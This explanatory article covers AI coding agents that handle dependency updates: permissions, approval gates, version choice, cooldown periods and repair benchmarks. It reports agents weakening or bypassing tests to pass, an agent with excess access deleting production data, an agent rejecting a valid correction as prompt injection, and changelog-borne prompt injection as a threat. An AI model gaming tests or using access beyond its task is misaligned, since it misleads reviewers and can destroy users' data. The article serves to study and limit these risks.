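# AI agents with limited authority in software delivery: dependency updates, releases, human approval and rollback

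## What the agent does between a code change and a running system

Software delivery is the work of getting changes in a program's source code to its users. Much of this work is maintenance. Most programs use third-party packages, called dependencies, whose maintainers keep publishing new versions with bug fixes, new features and security patches. A project that stays on old versions accumulates known vulnerabilities, but after each update its developers have to check that their own code still works. Software teams have long left part of this work to simple rule-based programs, and they now also give some of it to coding agents, which are language models that read a repository (the store of a project's code and its history), edit files and run commands in a loop to finish a task.

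What an agent can damage depends a good deal on where it acts on the path from code to users.

### One update, from registry to users

js-wacz is a small JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. It depends on glob, a package that finds files whose names match a pattern. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, use its move from glob 8.1.0 to glob 10.3.3 as the worked example for DepBench, their benchmark of 203 dependency updates that require changes to a project's own code.

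The maintainers of glob upload the new version to npm, a public package registry that stores every published version. js-wacz keeps using the old version until two files in its repository are edited. The manifest lists which versions of each dependency the project accepts. The lockfile records the exact versions installed, including those of transitive dependencies, the packages that glob itself brings in.

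The person or bot making that edit works on a branch, a parallel line of the code, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the platform keeps separate from the main code until someone merges it. GitHub and GitLab are the two platforms that matter most here, and GitLab calls a pull request a merge request. For js-wacz, GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, made the edit, and its commit changed only the manifest and the lockfile. A new pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), which installs the packages, builds the program and runs its tests.

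This update is a breaking change, meaning that it causes code written for the older version to fail or behave differently. Here the old code fails at the import line, because version 8 of glob exported a default object with a `sync` function attached, while version 10 offers a separately named function, `globSync`, instead. A person therefore added a second commit to the same pull request, changing the import and the call in the program and the matching lines in the test file. The pull request began as a manifest-only update and was merged into the main code as an update with code repair.

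Many teams require an authorised person to approve a change before it can be merged, and the platform enforces this approval gate. Merging alone does not change the software that users run. A build first turns the merged code into something a machine can install or run, and a release gives the result a version number and publishes it. For js-wacz, which is a package, the release is the last step, and other projects can then list the new version in their manifests. A company that runs a web service also has to deploy the new build, so that the production servers its customers use start running it.

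### The update bot, the coding agent and the pipeline

Three kinds of automation work between a code change and a running system. People easily confuse them because each can act in a repository under a machine account.

An update bot follows rules to compare the project's versions with the registry, edit the manifest and lockfile, and open a pull request. According to GitLab's *Dependency scanning auto-remediation*, GitLab's bot by default acts only on vulnerabilities of high severity or above and ignores fixes released in the last seven days. It proposes only patch and minor versions (the smaller steps in the usual numbering scheme, which are not supposed to break anything) and stops once a project has ten of its merge requests open. These defaults would have ruled out glob 10.3.3, because the step from 8 to 10 is a major one. Dependabot did propose that update, but it didn't rewrite the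 code that needed to change as a result.

A coding agent chooses its edits and doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps. Given the broken glob update, it would probably read the error, inspect what the new version exports, rewrite the affected lines and run the tests again. But it might also miss a second call to the old function, keep the old version, or weaken the test until it passes. Luo and colleagues found all these kinds of failure when they ran agents on DepBench.

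The pipeline runs steps that people wrote beforehand: install, build and test before the merge, then build, publish and deploy after it. It would fail the bare glob bump and pass the repaired one based only on the results of those steps, so a wrong change that passes the tests goes through just as a correct one does.

Bots as well as agents can change source code, so that alone does not distinguish them. Spotify's Fleet Management system had for years run scripts that rewrite code across thousands of software components. A script could also make the glob change, and make it identically everywhere. But scripts become long when they have to handle many exceptions. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that the script that updates dependencies for Maven, a Java build tool, grew past 20,000 lines as engineers added corner cases. For more complex changes, Spotify turned from migration scripts to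 an agent that takes its instructions from a prompt. The agent replaced only the step that rewrites the code, and Spotify kept its existing process for choosing repositories, opening pull requests, reviewing and merging. By the time of that account, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* gives a total of more than 2.5 million merged pull requests for automated maintenance. Most were auto-merged, meaning that the platform merged them without a person once the required checks had passed.

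Agents also tend to propose larger changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) measured pull requests to infrastructure code, the files that describe servers and networks. The median was 26 lines for automation bots, 71 for people and 302 for what the study calls silent agents, as opposed to disclosed ones. These were not dependency updates, so the figures are only a rough guide to those. Still, a reviewer used to approving two-line version bumps will probably have more to read when the author is an agent.

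### How agents came into dependency updates

Dependabot merged its first pull request in April 2017 and its millionth by July 2019, after GitHub had bought it. The millionth was a typical update, moving one package on a developer's personal blog from version 0.2.1 to 0.2.7, according to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged*. Finding an outdated package, updating it, looking up the release notes and submitting the change takes a few minutes by hand, and GitHub argued that the bot saves significant time over many updates.

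*Automated dependency updates* (hacks4oats, 2025), a GitLab design document from June 2025, proposed running dependabot-core, the library inside Dependabot, as a CI job and connecting the results to GitLab's Duo Agent Platform. The platform would help with the problems that update bots had left developers to fix by hand.

A Dependabot alert is a notice that a repository uses a package version with a known vulnerability. In March 2026, GitHub made it possible for teams to assign an alert to a named person (*Dependabot alert assignees are now generally available*, 2026). In April, it added the option to assign one to an AI agent (GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex). According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, the agent reads the security advisory, examines how the repository uses the package, opens a draft pull request with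 a proposed fix and tries to resolve any test failures that the update causes. A team can assign one alert to several agents and compare their drafts. GitHub suggests the feature for updates that break the build, for cases beyond Dependabot's "rule-based engine", and for compromised packages with no repaired version, where the agent can revert to the last version known to be safe.

People assign the work and review the result. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts*, only someone with write access to the repository can assign an alert. If the agent finds no fix, it remains the assignee, and people can read its log. GitHub also warns that agents can produce incomplete patches or introduce new problems, and tells users to review every patch. In June it extended its automatic checks to code from outside agents such as Claude and Codex. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party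 coding agents* (2026), these checks scan for vulnerabilities, compare newly added dependencies against GitHub's advisory database, and search for leaked secrets.

GitLab released its design as a beta in July 2026, in two parts with separate switches. The rule-based part opens the merge request. If the pipeline then fails on a breaking change, the agent reads the error logs, the dependency's changelog and the project's own use of the package, commits a repair to the same merge request and reruns the pipeline, according to GitLab's *Agentic breaking change resolution*. Turning on the agent also extends the version bumps to major versions, according to GitLab's release notes (2026). A team that enables the repair step therefore also receives riskier updates.

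### What "bounded" can mean

A "bounded" agent may be limited in its task, its permissions, what it can put into effect without human approval, or how much it can do that can't be undone. A system may be strict about one of these limits and lax about another.

In *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch*, ZenBusiness, a company that sells services to small businesses, describes a nightly agent built on Claude that reviews open Dependabot pull requests and merges the routine ones. An ordinary program limits the agent's task by checking, before the agent starts, whether the repository has opted in, whether the version step is within the size the repository allows, and whether the pull request can merge cleanly. The agent receives only the pull requests that pass, so it cannot override a failed check.

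Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of whether it follows its prompt. ZenBusiness's agent can approve, merge, label and comment on pull requests, but it works from a read-only copy of the code and has no tool for pushing files. The access token behind its tools would in principle allow a push, but the token stays outside the agent's sandbox. An instruction such as "do not change the code" is less reliable than these restrictions, because a model will usually follow it but may occasionally overlook it.

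The same system shows how easily enforced limits and written instructions get mixed. ZenBusiness has a rule that the agent must never merge a major update, and describes three layers of enforcement. One is a preliminary program that removes major updates wherever a repository's settings exclude them. Some repositories let them through because their teams want the agent's opinion. For those updates, the other two layers are both written instructions to a model that has a merge tool. Repeating an instruction may make a lapse less likely, but the model can still merge the update.

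How much an agent can put into effect without a person varies widely. GitHub's agents stop at a draft. GitLab (2026) promises in its beta announcement that auto-remediation "never merges on its own". When GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent, it also barred the developer who asks for a pull request from approving it, according to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*. ZenBusiness, by contrast, lets the agent merge patch and minor updates if the required checks pass and the agent judges that the tests would catch a regression. In seven weeks, across some thirty repositories, it merged about 250 updates and handed more than 800 back to people. ZenBusiness admits that it has no evaluation of whether the agent's judgement is good. It relies on the agent to hand back every doubtful case, which adds no work because a person would otherwise have reviewed the update anyway.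 A middle course is the staged write, in which the agent only requests a change and a separate job with its own permissions checks it and carries it out.

How much of an agent's work can be undone depends mostly on the stage it has reached. Before a merge, the team can simply delete an unwanted branch. After a merge, a revert undoes the change in the repository. After a deployment, the team needs a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier working version but does not by itself restore records that the bad version altered. A published package may already be on other people's machines, and data deleted without a backup cannot be recovered. Confining an agent to opening pull requests therefore puts a fairly strong limit on the irreversible changes it can make, provided that its credentials don't give it access to later stages.

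### Where the harm comes from

The most ordinary source of harm is a mistaken change. The new version or the repair is wrong but the tests pass anyway, without any attack and without the automation exceeding its authority. Luo and colleagues cite a case that Spotify reported in September 2026, in which an automated dependency upgrade passed the existing safety checks, failed after deployment and affected end users. A bot makes such mistakes when it applies its rule to a case the rule does not fit, and an agent can add an error of its own while repairing the first one. Narrow permissions do little to prevent either, since they allow the automation to open a bad pull request. Tests and reviewers have to catch these mistakes, and a quick rollback has to limit the harm from any that reach deployment.

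Hostile packages or text can also cause damage deliberately. Updating some dependencies runs code that comes with them, so a malicious version can act inside the update job before anyone has reviewed the pull request. This risk applies to plain bots too. GitLab's 2025 design addressed it with two accounts. The update job's account could write only to update branches, and the other account's only task was to open merge requests. Anyone who stole the job's token would be limited to unprotected branches. The beta instead uses one service account per project, which can push a branch and open a merge request but has few other permissions.

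Hostile text is mainly a danger to agents. An agent reads a changelog to decide what to do next, so an attacker who can write to the changelog can put instructions in it, whereas a bot only copies the text.

The remaining source is authority beyond the task, which turns a small error or a successful trick into a large loss. Teams often grant it for sensible reasons. GitLab's service account cannot push a container image (a packaged program ready to run), so update jobs fail in projects whose pipelines push one. GitLab's documented workaround is to give the account the full Developer role on that project, which the account then keeps for every later update. At PocketOS, a software company, a coding agent that had more access than its task required deleted production data.

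## Choosing a version and deciding when to adopt it

Every dependency update requires choosing which version to take and how soon after its release to take it. An update bot makes both choices by rule. A coding agent can look up a version, but it can also supply one from its training data. Unless something prevents it, the agent can install a release that is ten minutes old.

### Version numbers, ranges and pins

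Most publishers number their releases by semantic versioning, which gives each release a major, a minor and a patch number (10, 3 and 3 in glob 10.3.3). The publisher should raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for a new feature that leaves existing code working, and the major number for a change that may break existing code.

In a Python manifest, `requests==2.31.0` pins the requests package to a single version, while `requests>=2.31.0` is a range that also allows every later release. `pandas<2.0` allows only versions below 2.0. JavaScript manifests often use a shorthand such as `~4.17.21`, which allows 4.17.22 but not 4.18.0.

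The resolver, a part of the package manager, turns the manifest into a lockfile. It looks up each dependency's available versions in the registry and picks one that the manifest accepts, normally the newest. That version has its own dependencies, with their own version ranges, so the resolver repeats the process for those and for their dependencies in turn. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, some resolvers search for another combination and others install both. The resolver then writes the exact versions to the lockfile, which later installs use.

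If the newest release of `requests` is 2.34.2 when the resolver runs, a project with a lockfile will keep installing 2.34.2 after 2.35.0 comes out, until a person or a bot refreshes the lockfile. A project with the same version range but no lockfile will install 2.35.0 at its next clean build, without anyone deciding to upgrade. Most declared ranges accept new compatible releases automatically, according to research reviewed in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026), and a malicious release can spread the same way.

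Pinning prevents such surprises but also keeps old vulnerabilities in place. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) cites a finding by Cox and colleagues that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. Some of that gap may come from general neglect, since a team that ignores updates probably ignores other things too.

### Why a patch can still break code

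A version number is the publisher's claim about a release. npm and PyPI (the Python registry) don't test whether a "patch" is compatible with the version before it. Even a careful publisher can get this wrong, because users come to rely on behaviour the publisher never promised. For example, fixing a bug may break a program that works around it.

Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies of Maven packages, by Raemaekers and colleagues and by Ochoa and colleagues, that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases. They also cite work by Bogart and colleagues showing that practices for handling breaking changes differ between package ecosystems, so a rule that is safe enough in one language may be too loose in another.

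GitLab by default proposes only patch and minor versions, and ZenBusiness merges only those. Both rules reduce risk by excluding updates whose publishers have announced a breaking change. They still let through unannounced breaking changes, which only testing against the project's own code can find.

### Which versions agents choose

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared the versions that agents and people chose in real projects. They examined 117,062 dependency changes from 33,596 agent-written and 6,618 human-written pull requests, in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories and seven package ecosystems. They checked each version that a pull request added or moved to against a vulnerability database, counting only vulnerabilities that were already public when the author submitted the pull request, so the author could have known about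 them.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of these needing a major upgrade to reach a patched version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

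In most cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe version of the same package was already in the registry. Agents' vulnerable choices also tended to need larger upgrades to fix than humans' did, and more than a third needed a major upgrade. This suggests that agents were picking from old release lines, as one would expect of a model recalling version numbers from its training data, but Singla and colleagues didn't test that explanation. However, the vulnerabilities that agents introduced were less often critical (12.0%) than those that humans introduced (23.3%).

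The net figures, which favour the humans, are the weakest part of the comparison. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the agents and the humans were working on the same kinds of task, and their counts suggest not. The human pull requests contained nearly ten dependency changes each on average, and the agents' fewer than two. If some of the human ones were large clear-outs of old packages, they would have fixed many vulnerabilities at once, however well the versions were chosen. This problem also affects the difference between 2.46% and 1.64%, but less.

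The counts also depend on how a script reads manifests. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) used the same collection of pull requests, restricted to four languages that cover about four-fifths of the agents' work. They found 2,128 new dependencies, while the percentages in Singla and colleagues' study imply about 24,000 additions. The narrower scope probably can't explain a tenfold gap. Twist and Zhang also found that agents stated a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added, which they call good practice, though that holds only if the stated version is a good one.

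Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks across six ecosystems to test newer models under controlled conditions. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency, and they ran each one three times. They called a declared version stale if it ruled out the package's latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

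These averages combine very different results across package ecosystems. Neither model produced any stale versions in npm or PyPI, where the agents mostly ran commands such as `npm install`, which fetch the current version from the registry. GitHub Actions, the reusable steps from which teams build CI pipelines on GitHub, has no such command. The agents wrote those version numbers from memory, and all 30 runs of each model were stale. For instance, they wrote version 4 of the standard checkout step when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the stale rate falls to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. For Java packages on Maven, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, and DeepSeek had about three times as many stale results.

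An outdated version may have no vulnerabilities and is sometimes the right choice. Both models usually picked an old release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7, because newer releases no longer supported Java 7.

### Letting a lookup choose

These results point to a fairly simple design in which a program chooses the version from registry and advisory data, and the agent makes the code work with it. GitLab's design, as hacks4oats described it, already divides the work this way, with dependabot-core choosing the version.

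Sharma and colleagues built a version of this for agents that edit manifests themselves. Their tool, YUL, runs as a hook, a program that the agent's software calls before each file write or command. It compares every declared dependency with the registry, blocks the write if a version is stale, and gives the agent the version to use. The agents ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. The hook also blocks packages that don't exist. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register one and publish malicious code under it.

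In 11 of its runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, text planted by an attacker to steer the model. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and in one run its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist". It usually accepted the correction after checking, but in two runs it kept the old version. Because the hook checks every write, a model that rejects the correction can get stuck or avoid the dependency, but it can't override the hook in a manifest that the hook can parse.

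YUL's rule of always taking the latest release is unsuitable for most teams because an agent following it would choose even a package published a few minutes ago, when a malicious release is most dangerous. A better rule would select the newest version that falls within the project's allowed range, has no known vulnerability and has been public for some minimum time. If that version cannot work, as with Kotlin on Java 7, the agent can report the conflict and let a person decide whether to make an exception.

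Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would help show whether a team can simply write such a policy into the agent's prompt. Each task would run once with the version policy in the prompt and once without it, to separate following a rule from exercising judgement. Some tasks would require a safe version. Others would test whether the agent reuses a package the project already has, adds a new one only when needed, or uses the standard library instead. They have published the design but no agent scores.

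### Why waiting helps

In September 2025 an attacker phished the credentials of one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The added code rewrote cryptocurrency wallet addresses in browser applications. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the versions were live for roughly two hours before the community caught them and npm removed them. (Microsoft owns both GitHub and npm.)

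On 31 March 2026 an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used package for making web requests. Tanaka and colleagues recount that these versions brought in another dependency, which installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the machine. GitHub says these versions too were caught within a few hours.

Even when defenders catch a malicious release within a few hours, a bot can pick it up first. He et al., cited by Tanaka et al., found that 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily. Some projects merge the bot's updates automatically, and a malicious package with an install script can do damage in CI even before a merge.

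A waiting period keeps the project from adopting a new version during this early window. GitHub added this option, called "cooldown", to Dependabot in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot had adopted it by the end of April 2026, most often with a seven-day wait. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic configuration checker. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a version update, though teams can change the period or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

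Renovate has had a similar setting for years, originally because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had adopted it. Its recommended configuration now sets a three-day wait for npm packages, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these features. The same survey lists waiting periods in pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm for JavaScript, in uv, pip and Poetry for Python, and in Bundler for Ruby. pnpm turned on a one-day wait by default in version 11. Rust's Cargo has only an experimental waiting period, Go's is still a proposal, and the survey found no discussion of one for Maven or Gradle.

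A bot's waiting period controls which updates the bot proposes, but it doesn't affect a developer or coding agent who runs an install command directly. The package manager's waiting period covers those installs, and in pnpm it also applies to transitive dependencies. Renovate's *minimum release age* recommends configuring both. The package manager's setting is probably more important for coding agents, since they work by running commands.

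Both depend on a trustworthy publication date. The survey describes how Dependabot's check for GitHub Actions reads the date of the underlying commit, so a version committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. For container images, Renovate warns against relying on a creation date set by the publisher, because a malicious one could backdate it. Some kinds of update have no date. Renovate therefore proposes lockfile updates for Rust packages without checking their age and leaves a note for the reviewer to check it.

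### What waiting costs

Waiting also delays fixes. A simple model puts the two risks on the same scale. If a team adopts a release d days after publication, its expected loss is

L(d) = p_m · S(d) · C_m + p_v · h · d · C_v

The first half is the risk of installing a malicious release:

- p_m is the chance that the release is malicious.
- S(d) is the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected after d days.
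- C_m is the cost of installing one.

The second half is the risk of going without a fix:

- p_v is the chance that the release fixes a vulnerability in the project's current version.
- h is the chance, per day, that someone exploits that vulnerability against the project.
- C_v is the cost if they do.

The following values are purely illustrative: p_m = 0.0001, S(7) = 0.1, C_m = 1,000,000, p_v = 0.02, h = 0.0005 and C_v = 500,000. On the day of release nobody has detected anything, so S(0) = 1 and the expected loss is 0.0001 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 100. Waiting seven days reduces the malicious part of the loss to 10, but the delay adds 0.02 × 0.0005 × 7 × 500,000 = 35. The total is then 45, so waiting a week lowers the expected loss by 55 per release.

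If the release is known to fix a vulnerability in the installed version, p_v becomes 1. The saving is still 90, but the cost of waiting rises to 1,750. With these values, a week's wait costs more than it saves once the chance that a release contains a relevant fix exceeds about 5%. The wait should therefore not apply to known security fixes.

Dependabot opens security updates immediately and makes pnpm and Yarn ignore their own waiting periods for those updates, so that a project-level setting doesn't block the fix. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its wait automatically when the installed version has a published advisory. Basing the exemption on an advisory rather than the release's own description matters because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in a changelog, and an agent with discretion over the waiting period might waive it on that basis.

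The model can also be used to compare waits of different lengths. Going from three days to seven costs another 20 under the illustrative values. If S(7) is 0.1, the longer wait is worth it only if more than 30% of malicious releases are still undetected on day three. GitHub's account suggests that the true share is lower, at least for popular packages. It refers to a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. But Tanaka and colleagues stress that their data don't show that either three or seven days is the best choice.

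S(d) is hard to estimate. The survey of package managers reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. If those cases are representative, S(7) is nearer 0.2 than 0.1, and the saving is 80, still well above 35. But ten cases is a small sample, and the real S(7) is probably higher because any such list leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered yet. A backdoor designed to lie dormant for months would pass any practical waiting period. Waiting also doesn't protect against accidental vulnerabilities, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out, since nobody may notice them for years.

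### If everyone waits

The main objection to waiting periods is that they rely on somebody else going first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who haven't set a wait act as unpaid testers: they get hacked, others notice, and the registry removes the package before the cautious teams install it. It adds that if everyone waited seven days, the attack would come to light seven days later. In the model, S(d) depends on how many people install a release early, and it would fall more slowly as waiting became common. Waiting is already becoming common, because Dependabot now waits by default and, by an estimate that Tanaka and colleagues cite, accounts for more than 65% of dependency-management activity on GitHub.

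The reply is that many of those who detect malicious packages don't need to be victims, because security scanners can download a release as soon as it appears and examine it without running it in production. A commenter on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, argued in the thread *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* that a universal wait would amount to a review period in which only the scanners could see new packages.

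It is a good reply, but its strength depends on what share of attacks the scanners can find unaided. Datadog, which makes such a scanner, says that these tools catch a malicious package only when they have a rule for the specific signs the attacker leaves. In its account, GitHub credits "the community" with catching the chalk release but doesn't say whether a scanner or an affected user noticed it first.

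The free-rider essay itself accepts that scanners are improving and argues for giving them more time. It proposes moving the wait into the registry, where an upload queue would hold each new release for a few days before the public could install it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could inspect the release, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers, alerting them to any release that none of them had made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would also protect a developer installing a package on a laptop, or an agent working in a fresh environment, where no waiting period is configured.

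A team can't add an upload queue to npm or PyPI, so for now its only practical choice is whether to wait before adopting a new release. Ruby developers have an intermediate option in gem.coop, a community-run package server. According to the survey of package managers, it offers a separate address, still in beta, that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

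## Repairing the code that an update breaks, and testing the result

Most updates need no repair. Fan, Yin and Chen (2026), in *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, labelled 497 dependency-update pull requests on GitHub and found that 72 (14.5%) had needed real compatibility work. Their search terms included words like "fix", "rollback" and "API", so the share among ordinary updates is probably lower.

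An agent that worked on every update would therefore spend most of its time on pull requests that were already fine. A team can instead run CI first and call the agent only when the build fails, as GitLab's repair step does. Fan and colleagues tried to predict the need for repair earlier, with a small classifier that used only the pull request's title and a few flags, such as whether a bot had opened it. Sending only the top-ranked fifth of pull requests to an agent would save money, but it would cover just 37 of the 72 repairs.

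### The repair loop

When an update does break something, as the move to glob 10.3.3 did in js-wacz, the agent's loop would run roughly like this:

1. **Apply the version.** The agent changes the manifest and runs the package manager, which rewrites the lockfile. If Dependabot has already done this, the agent only confirms that 10.3.3 is installed.
2. **Build and test.** The program stops at `import glob from 'glob'`.
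3. **Find out what changed.** The agent can read the changelog or look inside the installed package, which exports a function called `globSync`.
4. **Find the affected code.** A search for `glob` turns up the import and the call `glob.sync(path)` in `index.js`. It also turns up the test file, which uses the old call to count the files it expects.
5. **Edit.** The import becomes `import { globSync } from 'glob'`, and `glob.sync(path)` becomes `globSync(path)`.
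6. **Test again.** If an error remains, the agent goes back to step 3.
7. **Stop.** The agent commits the repair if the tests pass. If it runs out of time or money first, it should report the failure and hand the update to a person.

Step 4 is easy to do badly because the first error message covers only the import. An agent that fixes just that line will hit a second error at the call. In JavaScript, if no test runs that call, the second error won't appear until a user triggers it.

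Earlier systems made a single pass. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud et al., 2025) gave a model each Java file that failed to compile, together with the error message. The best prompt added the failing line, a list of differences between the two library versions, and instructions to reason step by step. Across 103 breaking updates, the best of five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 78% of the individual compilation errors but only 27% of the builds. A single remaining error fails the build, so a system that can read the remaining errors and try again has a large advantage.

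### How often agents succeed

DepBench is the most demanding test so far of the whole loop. Luo and colleagues began with 4,660 merged pull requests that update bots had opened and people had then extended with changes to source code or tests. They split each one into a manifest patch m, a code repair c and a test patch t. If b is the repository before the update, ⊕ means "with this patch applied", and Ω installs, builds and tests the result, a task had to meet four conditions:

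- Ω(b) = pass. The project worked before the update.
- Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t) = fail. The new version breaks it if nobody repairs the code.
- Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass. The maintainers' repair fixes it.
- Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t) = fail. The repair doesn't work without the new version.

The last condition stops an agent from passing a task while leaving the old version in place. The glob example meets this condition because version 8 has no export called `globSync`. Only 203 candidates (4.4%) made it into the benchmark.

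Each agent received the old repository, an instruction to upgrade the dependency, and a 60-minute limit. It could download packages and read their documentation, but it couldn't open the project's page, where the maintainers' repair was public. The grader then added the hidden tests t and ran Ω. Luo and colleagues tested ten configurations, each combining a model with a harness (the program that runs the model and gives it tools), and gave each configuration one try per task.

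| Tasks solved, of 203 | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 70 (34.5%) | 81 (39.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | not run | 84 (41.4%) | 79 (38.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | not run | 57 (28.1%) | 53 (26.1%) |

The best result has a 95% confidence interval of 42.5% to 56.1%, and 65 of the tasks were not solved by any configuration. The harness mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code, so a team can't judge an agent's ability from the model alone.

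Each DepBench task was tried only once, so the figures also don't show how reliably an agent would solve the same task again. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs in *Who Broke Me?*, using 100 other broken updates and cheaper models. An agent using qwen3-coder solved an average of 49.7% of them over three rounds, but it solved only 33 of the 100 in all three rounds and 68 in at least one. A second try at DepBench's tasks would probably have turned some failures into passes and some passes into failures.

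The 49.3% figure applies only to updates that need code repair, not to routine version bumps. If 145 of every 1,000 updates needed repair, as in Fan and colleagues' sample, and an agent repaired 49.3% of those, people would have about 74 left to repair. This is only a rough illustration, because the two samples come from different projects. DepBench also leaves out upgrades that the maintainers gave up on, which may well be harder.

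The models in the table are no longer the newest. Luo and colleagues used a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to help classify failures, but didn't test it on the tasks. Current agents can probably do better than 49.3%, though it's hard to guess from this experiment how much better.

Pass rates are much higher on a second benchmark, also called DepBench, which Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DepRepair*. It contains 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 87.4% of them, even though it couldn't build the project or run any tests while working. These are well-known migrations, such as JUnit 4 to 5 and Vue 2 to 3, with published guides and many worked examples that the models have probably seen in training. The updates in Luo and colleagues' benchmark are more varied.

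Another problem is that Yang and colleagues report 83 passes and 21 empty patches for Codex on 95 tasks. Those add up to 104, so either one of the counts is wrong or some tasks pass without any repair. The 87.4% pass rate is therefore weak evidence about difficult upgrades, and not very solid evidence about easy ones.

### Where repairs go wrong

Luo and colleagues classified all 1,262 failed runs, allowing more than one label for each:

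| Failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No effective upgrade | 154 | 12.2% |
| Infrastructure or service failure | 74 | 5.9% |
| Tests weakened or bypassed | 71 | 5.6% |

Two language models assigned the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the categories mean little.

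One of the incomplete migrations involved renoglaab, a Go project that uses GitLab's client library. Version 1.0 of that library changed the type of its identifiers from `int` to `int64`. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the code that calls the library, but they left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`. The hidden test compared a list containing an `int64` with the agents' list containing an `int`. Go treats these as different types, so the test failed even though both lists held the number 1.

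Luo and colleagues present this as a failure to carry a change through the whole repository. However, the library's migration guide, which they quote, tells users either to adopt `int64` or to cast the values to `int`. The agents mixed the two, which might have worked, but the maintainers had chosen `int64` throughout and their tests accepted nothing else. At least some of the benchmark's failures may therefore be workable repairs that differ from the maintainers' own.

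The same two agents made a clearer mistake in the Gremlin case. ArcadeDB is a database that accepts queries in the Gremlin language through the TinkerPop library. Up to TinkerPop 3.7, adding one to the largest 64-bit integer returned a value, and ArcadeDB had a test for this. TinkerPop 3.8 deliberately raises an overflow error instead, a change described in its upgrade guide. The agents overrode part of the library to keep ArcadeDB's old behaviour. They treated the new behaviour as a fault to fix, although the upgrade required ArcadeDB to adopt it.

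This kind of change is hard to diagnose because nothing has disappeared from the library. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark entirely from such cases. In one of them, a chatbot plugin for choosing a coffee shop upgrades lodash, a JavaScript utility library, from version 3 to 4. In version 3, `_.sample(venues, 3)` returned three random venues. Version 4 ignores the 3 and returns one venue, and returning several now requires a new function, `_.sampleSize`. The plugin still runs, but six of its tests fail with error messages that point to the test file and don't mention lodash. The agent kept rewriting the function that picks the winning venue until it had used all 100 of its steps.

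In about two thirds of the failed runs in that study, the agent never identified the library function responsible. The agent read neither the library's documentation nor its code in 61% of the runs with qwen3-coder and 83% of those with GLM-4.5-Air. These are low-priced models, and stronger ones seem to investigate more. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, agents using GPT-5.5 inspected the dependency's code or interface in 151 to 178 of their 203 runs, depending on the harness.

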